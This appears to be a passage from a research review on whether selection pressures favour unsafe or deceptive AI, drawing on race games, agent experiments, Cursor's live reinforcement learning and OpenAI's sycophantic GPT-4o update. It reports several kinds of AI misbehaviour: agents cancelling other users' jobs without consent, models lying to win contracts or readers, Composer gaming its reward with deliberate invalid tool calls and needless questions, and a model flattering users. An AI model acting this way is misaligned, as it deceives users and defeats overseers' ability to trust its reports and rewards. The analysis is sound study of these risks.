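Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model into a game for people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, choosing Safe earned a player 1 unit against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while choosing Unsafe earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. Safe moved the player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

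The winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A player who finished behind did not face this risk.

Within a single round, unsafe conduct earns 1.4 more than safe conduct against either kind of rival, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones, so the round is far from a Harmony game. Only the setback at the end can make safe conduct the better choice. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, for players who never change their conduct, unsafe conduct is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk is below 51.5%, and safe conduct is the only one if it is above 92.1%. Between these values, both are equilibria.

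When players can react to each other, unconditional safety is not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments, because a rival can be unsafe once, stay half a step ahead, and win the prize at little risk. In a nine-round race, a single unsafe move carries a 10% risk even in the most dangerous treatment. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, players in equilibrium are unsafe throughout. When it is 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move, so both play safe throughout.

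People did not behave as this analysis predicts. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Most choices were therefore unsafe even where safe conduct was the only equilibrium. The data also supported neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered: that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that people with a greater taste for gambling would choose it more often. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results.

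The other findings come from exploratory analyses of 338 players. The clearest is that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high as after a safe choice by the rival. The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker, although it gives the paper its title. The effect appears after rounds in which both players were safe, and it is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048). In the simple version, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

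The experiment also shows why the timing of a setback matters. If companies copied one another during the race, before any setback, unsafe conduct would spread even if every company had met thousands of others, because unsafe companies would have earned more in every round, whoever their rivals were.

Which conduct spreads after a race depends on how companies copy each other. At a maximum risk of 93%, safe conduct is the only equilibrium between players who never change their conduct. Yet an unsafe player racing a safe one earns 8.5 units on average, while the safe one earns 5.4. The unsafe player earns about 122 units in 7% of races and nothing in the rest. If companies look only at the rival they have just raced and copy in proportion to the gap in earnings, these rare large wins make unsafe conduct spread. If they copy whoever earned more, they choose safe conduct 93% of the time.

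### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time, and people chose it 56% of the time. The rate differed far more between models than it had between risk levels among people.

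The best predictor of unsafe choices also varied. It was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano, and the assigned risk for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading.

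The agents probably don't make such choices by calculating payoffs. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly in only 22% of tests and worked out expected payoffs in 17%. Its rate of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. They did not report the same test for the seven models, so it is unclear how well those would do on it. An equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to what a given agent will do when it is first deployed. It is a better guide to which agents gain once people start to copy the successful ones, but neither experiment included copying.

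### Users who notice

In the race model, being caught is a matter of chance. Users could make it more likely by checking products and abandoning unsafe ones. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users, developers and regulators as three populations whose members imitate the most successful of their own kind. Safe development pays if

u × x × z > cost of safety,

where u is the fine for unsafe development, x is the share of users who adopt AI, and z is the share of regulators who enforce the rules. With their figures, a fine of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, x times z must exceed one third.

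In the basic version of the model, regulators stop enforcing (z falls to zero) whatever the fine, because enforcement costs them money and brings in none. *Discerning users* adopt AI only if its regulator has a good record. Regulators receive funding of 4 when users adopt, so with discerning users they lose that funding if they stop enforcing. The population can then reach full adoption and safe development if enforcement costs 0.5, but not if it costs 5, which is more than the funding.

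*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) leaves out regulators and lets users check the product over repeated encounters. In one example, a developer earns 4 per round from a user, safety costs 0.5 and the fine for unsafe conduct is 0.1. With a user who never checks, a safe developer makes 3.5 per round and an unsafe one makes 3.9. A user who checks leaves after the first bad round, so the unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round over ten rounds. These figures imply that safe conduct is more profitable when more than about 11% of users check.

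Checking is a burden on users, however, so once all developers are safe, users who don't check do better than those who do. The number of checkers then falls until unsafe development becomes the better strategy again. In simulations by Bashir and colleagues, developers became safe and stayed safe when the burden of checking was small. When it was an eighth of the benefit of a safe product, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. When it was a quarter of the benefit, users stopped using AI and developers stayed unsafe.

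Discerning users can therefore make safe development profitable without making it the only equilibrium. In both models, if unsafe products harm their users, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody adopts AI and no developer invests in safety, and a larger fine doesn't remove it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, expect small changes in incentives or regulation to have large effects that depend on earlier events, which is how a system with two equilibria would behave. In Bashir and colleagues' model, if even unsafe products leave users better off than having none, a fine larger than the cost of safety is enough to make safe development with full adoption the only equilibrium, even if no users check whether products are safe.

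In these models, unlike in the race, a developer plays with users and competes with other developers, whom it never plays. The comparison between partners that favours defectors under fast selection in Roca and colleagues' model therefore does not occur here, even if each developer has had only a few users.

### Agents that share resources

Deployed agents also deal with one another directly, often over something they must share. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each agent served a different user. The 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes. Teams did worse in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with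 64% for the single agent.

Most of the failures do not look like agents taking what they could for their own users. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the clinic, agents often knew that a patient was urgent but offered a later day or a place on a waiting list. Three rules, including one to book urgent patients the same day, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. If agents had gained by defecting, these rules would probably have helped much less.

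In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually had better group results than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference looks like defection, but it may have helped the group by freeing the budget for more important jobs. Paliskara and colleagues measured results mainly for the group, so their figures don't show whether an agent's own user gained from its interference, and a payoff table would need that information.

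*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an even purer failure of coordination. Groups of nine agents saw the same record and had to spread their requests over the available resources, but they tended to choose alike. Groups of one model completed an average of 5.1 out of eight jobs when all nine agents were given the same number, and 7.3 when each was given a different number. The total number of requests for one of the resources hardly changed, but the requests were better distributed among the groups. In such a task, the best choice depends on what the others do, and an agent that departs from the common choice helps itself and the group.

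### Where the premise holds

Safe conduct can be the only equilibrium when no single prize outweighs ordinary revenue and unsafe developers either bear most of the losses from their own failures or are caught often enough by others. A mature market with effective inspections comes closest to meeting these conditions. Safe conduct is not the only equilibrium in a short race for a dominant position, or when the damage falls on rivals who took precautions. Agents that share budgets and calendars have a different problem, since they mostly fail to divide the work.

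Slower selection does not help safe conduct when unsafe conduct earns more on average. In the long race with r at 0.4 and no chance of being caught, a company facing a safe rival earns 1 per round if it is safe and 1.44 if it is unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 0.6 if it is safe and 1.2 if it is unsafe. If every company raced a thousand others before any company copied another, unsafe conduct would only win more reliably. If unsafe conduct were detected in half of all rounds, an unsafe company would earn 0.72 against a safe rival and 0.9 against an unsafe one, while a safe company would earn 1.8 against an unsafe rival. Safe conduct would then be the better choice against either rival, and a safe company would also earn more than the unsafe one it met, so safe conduct would spread at any pace of selection.

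## Whether unsafe variants beat their rivals in experiments

The payoffs in the race models are assumptions, and the race experiments did not let successful agents spread. In other experiments, researchers copied, retrained or rewrote language-model agents according to their results. Harmful behaviour often became more common, but mostly for reasons that don't depend on the speed of selection. It either accompanied something that earned a reward or may have helped an agent win a zero-sum contest. The best figures for b and c come from repeated games, where aggressive agents earned more than their cooperative partners, though usually by a very small margin.

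### Harm as a by-product

Two traits are *correlated* if agents that have more of one tend to have more (or less) of the other. Selection for one then also changes the other, even if nobody rewards it. Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market illustrates this. Their agents all ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent received the same problem, which combined two products of five-digit numbers, and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer, while in the other they lost nothing for mistakes but paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) of output. The agents had no information about these rules and no memory of earlier rounds.

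Each agent started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In the market with fines, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even. A wrong answer cost a net 400 units, so three in a row bankrupted a new agent. At the initial accuracy of 37%, about a quarter of new agents would go bankrupt this way. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per round. The first agents used about 310, enough to bankrupt them in their fifth round. To replace a bankrupt agent, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round.

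Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control without payments, replacing two random agents per round with altered copies of other random agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| no payments, random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

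The changes in the control are not statistically significant. If they are real, rewriting a prompt tends to make answers longer and more accurate even without selection, so selection explains only part of the rise to 94%. Selection is the likely cause of the fall to 10%, because the fall went against that tendency and the market that charged for tokens replaced about as many agents per round as the control did (1.99 and 2). The odds of a wrong answer in that market rose from 1.7 in the first round to 9 in the last. If right and wrong answers were two types, wrong ones would have had a selective advantage σ of about 0.07 per round.

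The Price equation shows how selection can change a trait that the market doesn't price. Suppose the number of copies an agent leaves, w, depends linearly on a single priced trait y, with slope β. For any other trait z, the selection term cov(w, z) is then β cov(y, z). In the market that charged for tokens, y was answer length, and β was negative because longer answers cost more. Length and accuracy were positively correlated (0.82 across 1,751 agents), so accuracy fell. The correlation was almost as strong in the control, which suggests that it arises because the model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes when it writes out its working. Prompts from the last rounds of the token-charging market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

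These agents never dealt with each other, so an agent's payoff did not depend on what the others did (in the notation of the games, a = b and c = d). In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that used 160 tokens lost 60 units a round, and one that used 443 lost 343. The careless agent is ahead whether it is compared with one rival or with the whole population, so the speed of selection cannot change which agent gains.

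The experiment also shows that selection can work on very short records. Because the ranking used profit per round, an agent could be copied after a single answer. In the market with fines, a newcomer that had been right once ranked equal to an agent that had been right twenty times. Some lucky but inaccurate agents must have been copied, yet accuracy still reached 94%. This agrees with Hauert and Miękisz's result that short records make selection noisier but do not reverse it, as long as the rivals have not played each other.

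Charging agents for mistakes as well as tokens could stop the decline if the fine were large enough. Pilgrim and colleagues propose a market with both charges as a next experiment, and their averages allow a rough estimate of the fine needed. The accurate agents used 283 more tokens per answer than the careless ones and made 84 fewer mistakes per 100 answers, so they would earn more only if the fine per mistake exceeded about 337 units (283/0.84). Someone would also have to check the answers, which many buyers of AI services don't do.

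Pilgrim and colleagues chose the link between length and accuracy because it was well known. Other links are harder to foresee. The researchers mention that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated ways, and that training for human approval can produce flattery at the expense of accuracy.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to compete for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated readers, all played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most readers preferred. The next table shows the results for a variant that also trained the model to predict the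 readers' comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%. A separate AI model judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
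| elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, while the trained model called it silicone, which the product description did not support. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less often false, though they encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often (1.4%, up from 1.0%).

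Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* also makes the trade-off look clearer than it is, because it pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share for Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation for Qwen, which El and Zou trained by a different method.

False claims also can't account for most of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were false, so even if each of them won a comparison that an honest pitch would have lost, they would add only 2.6 points. By the same reasoning, false claims could account for at most 4.8 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained on social media posts. At least part of each gain therefore came from something else that readers liked, such as more vivid or specific writing, and false claims may have been mainly a by-product of it. This reasoning sets no useful limit for the election messages, because the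 share of false messages was larger than the gain.

El and Zou tested one of these results on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56%). The trained model was therefore more popular with real readers as well as simulated ones, but the test did not measure whether the false descriptions in particular were more persuasive.

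### Contests for a fixed prize

In El and Zou's training, the two messages competed directly for the same readers, and a single comparison decided which one the model learned from. Fast selection favours defectors in the Harmony game under these conditions. But a contest with one winner cannot be a Harmony game in which the defector beats its partner. Let each payoff be the probability of winning. Two honest contestants each win half the time, as do two deceptive ones, so a and d are both 0.5. When an honest contestant meets a deceptive one, one of them must win, so b + c = 1.

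If a deceptive contestant beats an honest one more than half the time, c is above 0.5 and b is below it. Then c is greater than a, and d is greater than b, so deception is the better choice against either kind of rival and spreads at any speed of selection. If the deceptive contestant wins less than half the time, honesty is the better choice against either rival and spreads at any speed. The speed could matter only if deception also reduces the total available to win, as in the marketplace, where misleading agents spoil bargains.

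Ying and colleagues set up a bidding contest that comes close to this pure form. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract that neither could fully deliver. In one scenario, a junior developer was cheap enough but too slow, while a senior one was fast enough but too expensive. GPT-4o played the client and received only the bidders' statements. It also served as an auditor, which received the bidders' true abilities and counted their false claims. One bidder then reviewed a session and rewrote its own strategy once. Nobody copied the winners or dropped the losers, so any change came from the agent's rewrite rather than from selection among variants.

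Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The table averages their results. The instructions explicitly allowed deception in half of the tests and did not mention it in the other half.

| Instructions | Stage | Contracts won | Turns with a false claim | Sessions with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deception not mentioned | before rewriting | 6% | 48% | 88% |
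| deception not mentioned | after rewriting | 37% | 63% | 94% |
| deception allowed | before rewriting | 7% | 67% | 94% |
| deception allowed | after rewriting | 41% | 76% | 95% |

Winning and lying both increased, but the middle rows make it doubtful that one caused the other. Agents permitted to deceive lied in 67% of their turns before rewriting and won 7% of contracts, while agents without permission lied in 63% of their turns after rewriting and won 37%. The new strategies must have improved the bids in some other way.

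The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The figures from before the rewriting match those from a simpler contest in which each bidder made one proposal. The client had instructions to name a winner, yet the two bidders' win rates in that contest add up to at most 16%. The last two columns should also agree when a session has only one turn, but they don't. Ying and colleagues explain neither discrepancy.

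Their debates between different models, held before any rewriting, are more useful because the two win rates always add up to 100%. The bidder that lied in more of its turns won most of the contracts in eight of these 14 match-ups. The comparison is crude, since the models differ in other ways and the second-named bidder won ten of the match-ups. It gives little reason to think that c is far above 0.5. Nearly all the bidders lied in most sessions, so the experiment mainly measured d, how liars fare against other liars.

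In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues also steered the rewriting by telling some agents that lying would ruin their reputation and others that truthfulness was a disadvantage. Gemini won every contract after the advice to be honest, and Kimi won 90% after the advice to deceive. The advice to be honest lowered the share of Gemini's turns with false claims to about 40%, from 82% without advice. But the number of false claims per session rose from about 3.7 to more than five. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although by their own definition the measure counts false claims.

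The paper's strongest evidence for an advantage of deception is that deceptive strategies carried over better to new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every contract when they used deceptive strategies from one scenario in nine others, while Qwen won 67% with the honest strategy. That difference amounts to three of the nine scenarios. It suggests that deceptive strategies may be easier to reuse, but it is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title that deception wins when agents evolve.

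### Payoffs between cooperative and aggressive agents

Games in which agents can gain from working together show all four payoffs more clearly. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment with such a game. Twelve agents each began with 10 units of a resource. In each of twelve rounds, they were paired at random, and one agent in each pair could give the other any part of its holdings. The recipient got twice the amount given. The giver could see what its partner had given in the previous round, and to whom, and could follow the chain back for up to three rounds. After the game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

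Cooperation developed in three of the five populations that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where agents gave away 50% to 54% of their holdings on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation never develops below some threshold of initial generosity, as in a Stag Hunt. Giving brought no lasting improvement to the Gemini 1.5 Flash populations, and resources declined in all five GPT-4o populations. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, the Claude populations did better on average and the Gemini ones did worse, because Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters.

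Selection may not have been the main cause of these differences. The experiment had no control without selection, and new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, this tendency falls under the second term, which is separate from selection. There is also some sign of selection. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors had given more than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

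The payoffs in this game favour defectors at any selection speed unless givers react to their partners' records. Suppose two agents take turns as giver, and a cooperator gives 5 units. Two cooperators then gain 5 each (a = 5), a cooperator paired with a defector loses 5 (b = −5), the defector gains 10 (c = 10), and two defectors gain nothing (d = 0). This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude's more successful populations avoided the dilemma's usual outcome by giving less to agents that had given little.

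The three models that Vallinder and Hughes used are now old, and their ranking may no longer apply. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative. The study used a different game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so it was not a replication. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into computer programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar prompted each model in three ways: directly, through a realistic story such as a trade negotiation, or with an extra step in which the model criticised and revised its own strategy.

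The average payoffs per round form a new game in which the moves are whole strategies. A player cooperates by sending a cooperative strategy into the match and defects by sending an aggressive one. The table shows five of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

| Model and prompt | a | b | c | d | c − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 2.982 | 1.890 | 1.893 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
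| Claude Sonnet 4.6, story | 3.000 | 1.507 | 1.917 | 1.242 | 0.410 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct | 3.000 | 1.074 | 1.079 | 1.017 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised | 2.685 | 2.259 | 2.405 | 2.159 | 0.146 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised | 2.998 | 1.470 | 2.288 | 1.486 | 0.818 |

In nine of the twelve combinations, a is greater than c and b is greater than d, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a Harmony game. The other three, including the last row of the table, are Stag Hunts. Repetition causes the change because cooperative strategies stop cooperating with a partner that keeps defecting, so an aggressive strategy loses far more than it gains. But c is greater than b in all twelve, so the nine Harmony games meet both payoff conditions under which fast selection favours defectors in Roca and colleagues' model. Zúñiga Bolívar does not discuss this result, which follows from comparing the published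 payoffs.

However, the aggressive agent's lead is usually tiny. It is below 0.1 points per round in seven of the twelve combinations. For GPT-5.4 Mini with the direct prompt, it averages 0.005 points per round, or 5 points over a 1,000-round match, which is what a player earns by defecting once against a cooperator.

Such small leads leave fast selection little to work with. In Roca and colleagues' model, the limit on s below which a rare defector spreads among cooperators can also be written as

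1 + (c − b)/(2(a − c)).

For the nine Harmony games, this limit lies between 1.00 and 1.26, so aggressive agents could spread from small numbers if selection followed every match, but not if it followed every second match. Even with selection after every match, their advantage would be slight. After playing a cooperative agent, an aggressive agent has a 56% chance of reproducing rather than its opponent for Claude with the story prompt, and under 52% in the other eight games, compared with 75% in the marketplace example.

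Zúñiga Bolívar also simulated selection among these strategies in populations of twelve agents. When each kind began with equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the combination, compared with 33% expected by chance. When aggressive agents made up eight of the twelve at the start, they took over in 12% to 65% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance. Aggression was therefore at a disadvantage in every combination, including the three Stag Hunts.

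When each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, aggressive takeovers became more common in all twelve combinations, reaching 14% to 40% from equal starting numbers. A cooperative strategy that punishes defection can also punish an accidental one, which can start a cycle of retaliation with another cooperator. This problem would arise at any speed of selection. It matters for deployed agents because they may misread one another's messages or fail to carry out their intended actions.

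An aggressive agent's lead per round also depends on the length of the encounter. If it gains 5 points from one unanswered defection, its lead is 0.005 per round in a match of 1,000 rounds but 0.5 in a match of ten. Agents that bargain once with a stranger have encounters closer to ten rounds, or even shorter. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between language models and classic strategies in which the chance of a match ending after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%. At 75%, matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which hurt them badly in hostile populations.

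Shorter matches change the payoffs of each encounter by leaving less time for retaliation, but they don't reduce the number of encounters before selection, as faster selection would. In these tournaments, all 24 agents played each other, so 276 matches preceded every selection event, whatever their length.

### Changing the number of encounters

Most experiments of this kind hold the number of encounters per selection event constant, and some methods do not include it as a variable. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), for example, measured the average payoff of each type of agent against every other type and used the results in the replicator equation, which assumes slow selection.

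One experiment varies the number of encounters while keeping the payoffs fixed. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Three models had written the assistants' strategies in advance, following instructions to be either collective-minded or selfish. The assistants played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. After a set number of games, each user looked at the result of one other user, picked at random, and was more likely to adopt that user's model and instruction if that result was better than their own. The new assistant then received a fresh strategy from the same model and instruction.

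The experiments used three types of game. In the public goods game, players could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone. In the collective risk game, at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third game, players shared a resource, such as a forest, that could collapse if too many of them took too much. In the main experiment, each assistant played 4 games between selection events. Willis and colleagues then raised the number to 16. The table shows the share of users with collective-minded assistants after 2,000 generations.

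| Game | Group size | 4 games per assistant | 16 games per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| public goods | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| collective risk | 4 | 18% | 19% |
| shared resource | 4 | 56% | 54% |
| public goods | 64 | 11% | 10% |
| collective risk | 64 | 9% | 9% |
| shared resource | 64 | 19% | 20% |

Allowing four times as many encounters between rounds of selection thus changed almost nothing. Willis and colleagues had reason to expect some effect, because when each assistant plays few games, a collective-minded one may happen to meet only others of its kind and attract imitators, as in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model. Any such effect was too small to show in the results.

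The lack of an effect fits Hauert and Miękisz's account, at least for the small groups. An assistant that plays 4 games in groups of four meets at most 12 of the 511 others, so two assistants being compared have played each other in at most about 2% of cases. With 16 games, the figure is at most about 9%. The number of games before selection should make little difference when the assistants being compared have not met. The copying rule was also nearly proportional to the difference in payoffs, as Fontanari's argument requires.

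However, the experiment was not designed to show fast selection reversing a win for cooperators. All three games are social dilemmas, in which selfish play can be advantageous even when selection is slow, so cooperators had no such win to lose. Even the faster version involved 512 games between selection events in groups of four, far more than the one or two that matter for the payoffs Zúñiga Bolívar measured. No published experiment appears to combine a Harmony game between AI agents with selection after so few encounters, or to let agents compete only with the partners they have just played.

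Willis and colleagues also varied the strength of selection, meaning how strongly users responded to differences in payoff, not how soon they responded. In the public goods game with groups of four, the share of collective-minded assistants fell from 53% under weak selection to 18% under strong selection. The share was lower under strong selection in all six combinations of game and group size, although in one the difference was only two percentage points.

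Groups sometimes did better with a smaller share of collective-minded assistants. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, strong selection reduced that share to 12%, but welfare was 94% of the possible range, compared with 83% under weak selection. Most users had switched to Gemini assistants with the selfish instruction, which managed the resource well in small groups. In groups of 64 playing the same game, selfish GPT and Claude assistants made up the majority under strong selection, and welfare was only 8% of the possible range.

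## How many interactions precede each choice between AI variants

Willis and colleagues set their simulated users to switch assistants after 4 or 16 games each. In real deployments, the number depends on how companies release their systems and how patient their customers are. Companies rarely publish it, so most of the figures below are estimates from other numbers they publish. Most products interact with users, not with rival products, so s would be zero by the strict definition, as it was in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market. These estimates therefore also count an exchange between a variant and a user as an encounter.

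### Training on live use

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates some of its models several times a day. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint to users and collect the data for the next one. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, which works out at 25 to 33 million per cycle.

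Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't accept.

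Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that writes and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' exchanges with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through coding tests and releases it if the results are good. Even if an average exchange used 100,000 tokens, every billion tokens would cover 10,000 exchanges.

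These cycles take very little calendar time, but s is in the thousands or millions. Most of the change also happens before any choice between variants. Adjusting the weights alters an existing variant, so it belongs to the second term of the Price equation. Selection comes at the end, when Cursor decides from tests whether to replace the old checkpoint.

Cursor has a commercial reason to pool so much data, because the improvements it looks for are small. In a comparison that gave some users an improved Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. If users had previously been dissatisfied with one exchange in ten, a company would need about 140,000 exchanges with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative fall of 3.13%. Choosing between such versions after a few encounters would be almost random.

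Large samples did not prevent Composer from learning to cheat. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never get a negative reward. If the reward were 1 for success and −1 for failure, an attempt with a 30% chance of success would get −0.4 on average, while an invalid call would get 0. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but there Cursor wanted the model to hold back when in doubt. Cursor solved the problem in Composer by counting invalid calls as failures.

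Composer's other exploit looked more like good behaviour, because users want an agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking, so it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and corrected the reward.

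The reward was at fault in both cases, and more data would have made the problem worse. With more examples, Composer would have learned more reliably that a broken call is better than a probable failure.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes cheating easier to detect. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and engineers can learn from every exploit what to fix. This argument is convincing for faults that users notice, such as a needless question or a failed command, but less so for a security hole that nobody finds for a year. People outside the exchange also give no feedback.

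The samples may also shrink. Most users currently react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and get user feedback only every few hours. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If one organisation's programmers gave their version 1,000 tasks a day, spread evenly around the clock, a five-hour cycle would include about 200 tasks. That is far smaller than Composer's current sample, but well above the handful of encounters at which defectors win in the Harmony example.

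### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It is a useful case because both OpenAI and journalists have described how the company chose it over other variants.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers created many candidates and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some of its users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and to praise the user.

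OpenAI explained its decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression before launch. It gave the good results more weight than these few subjective doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

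OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

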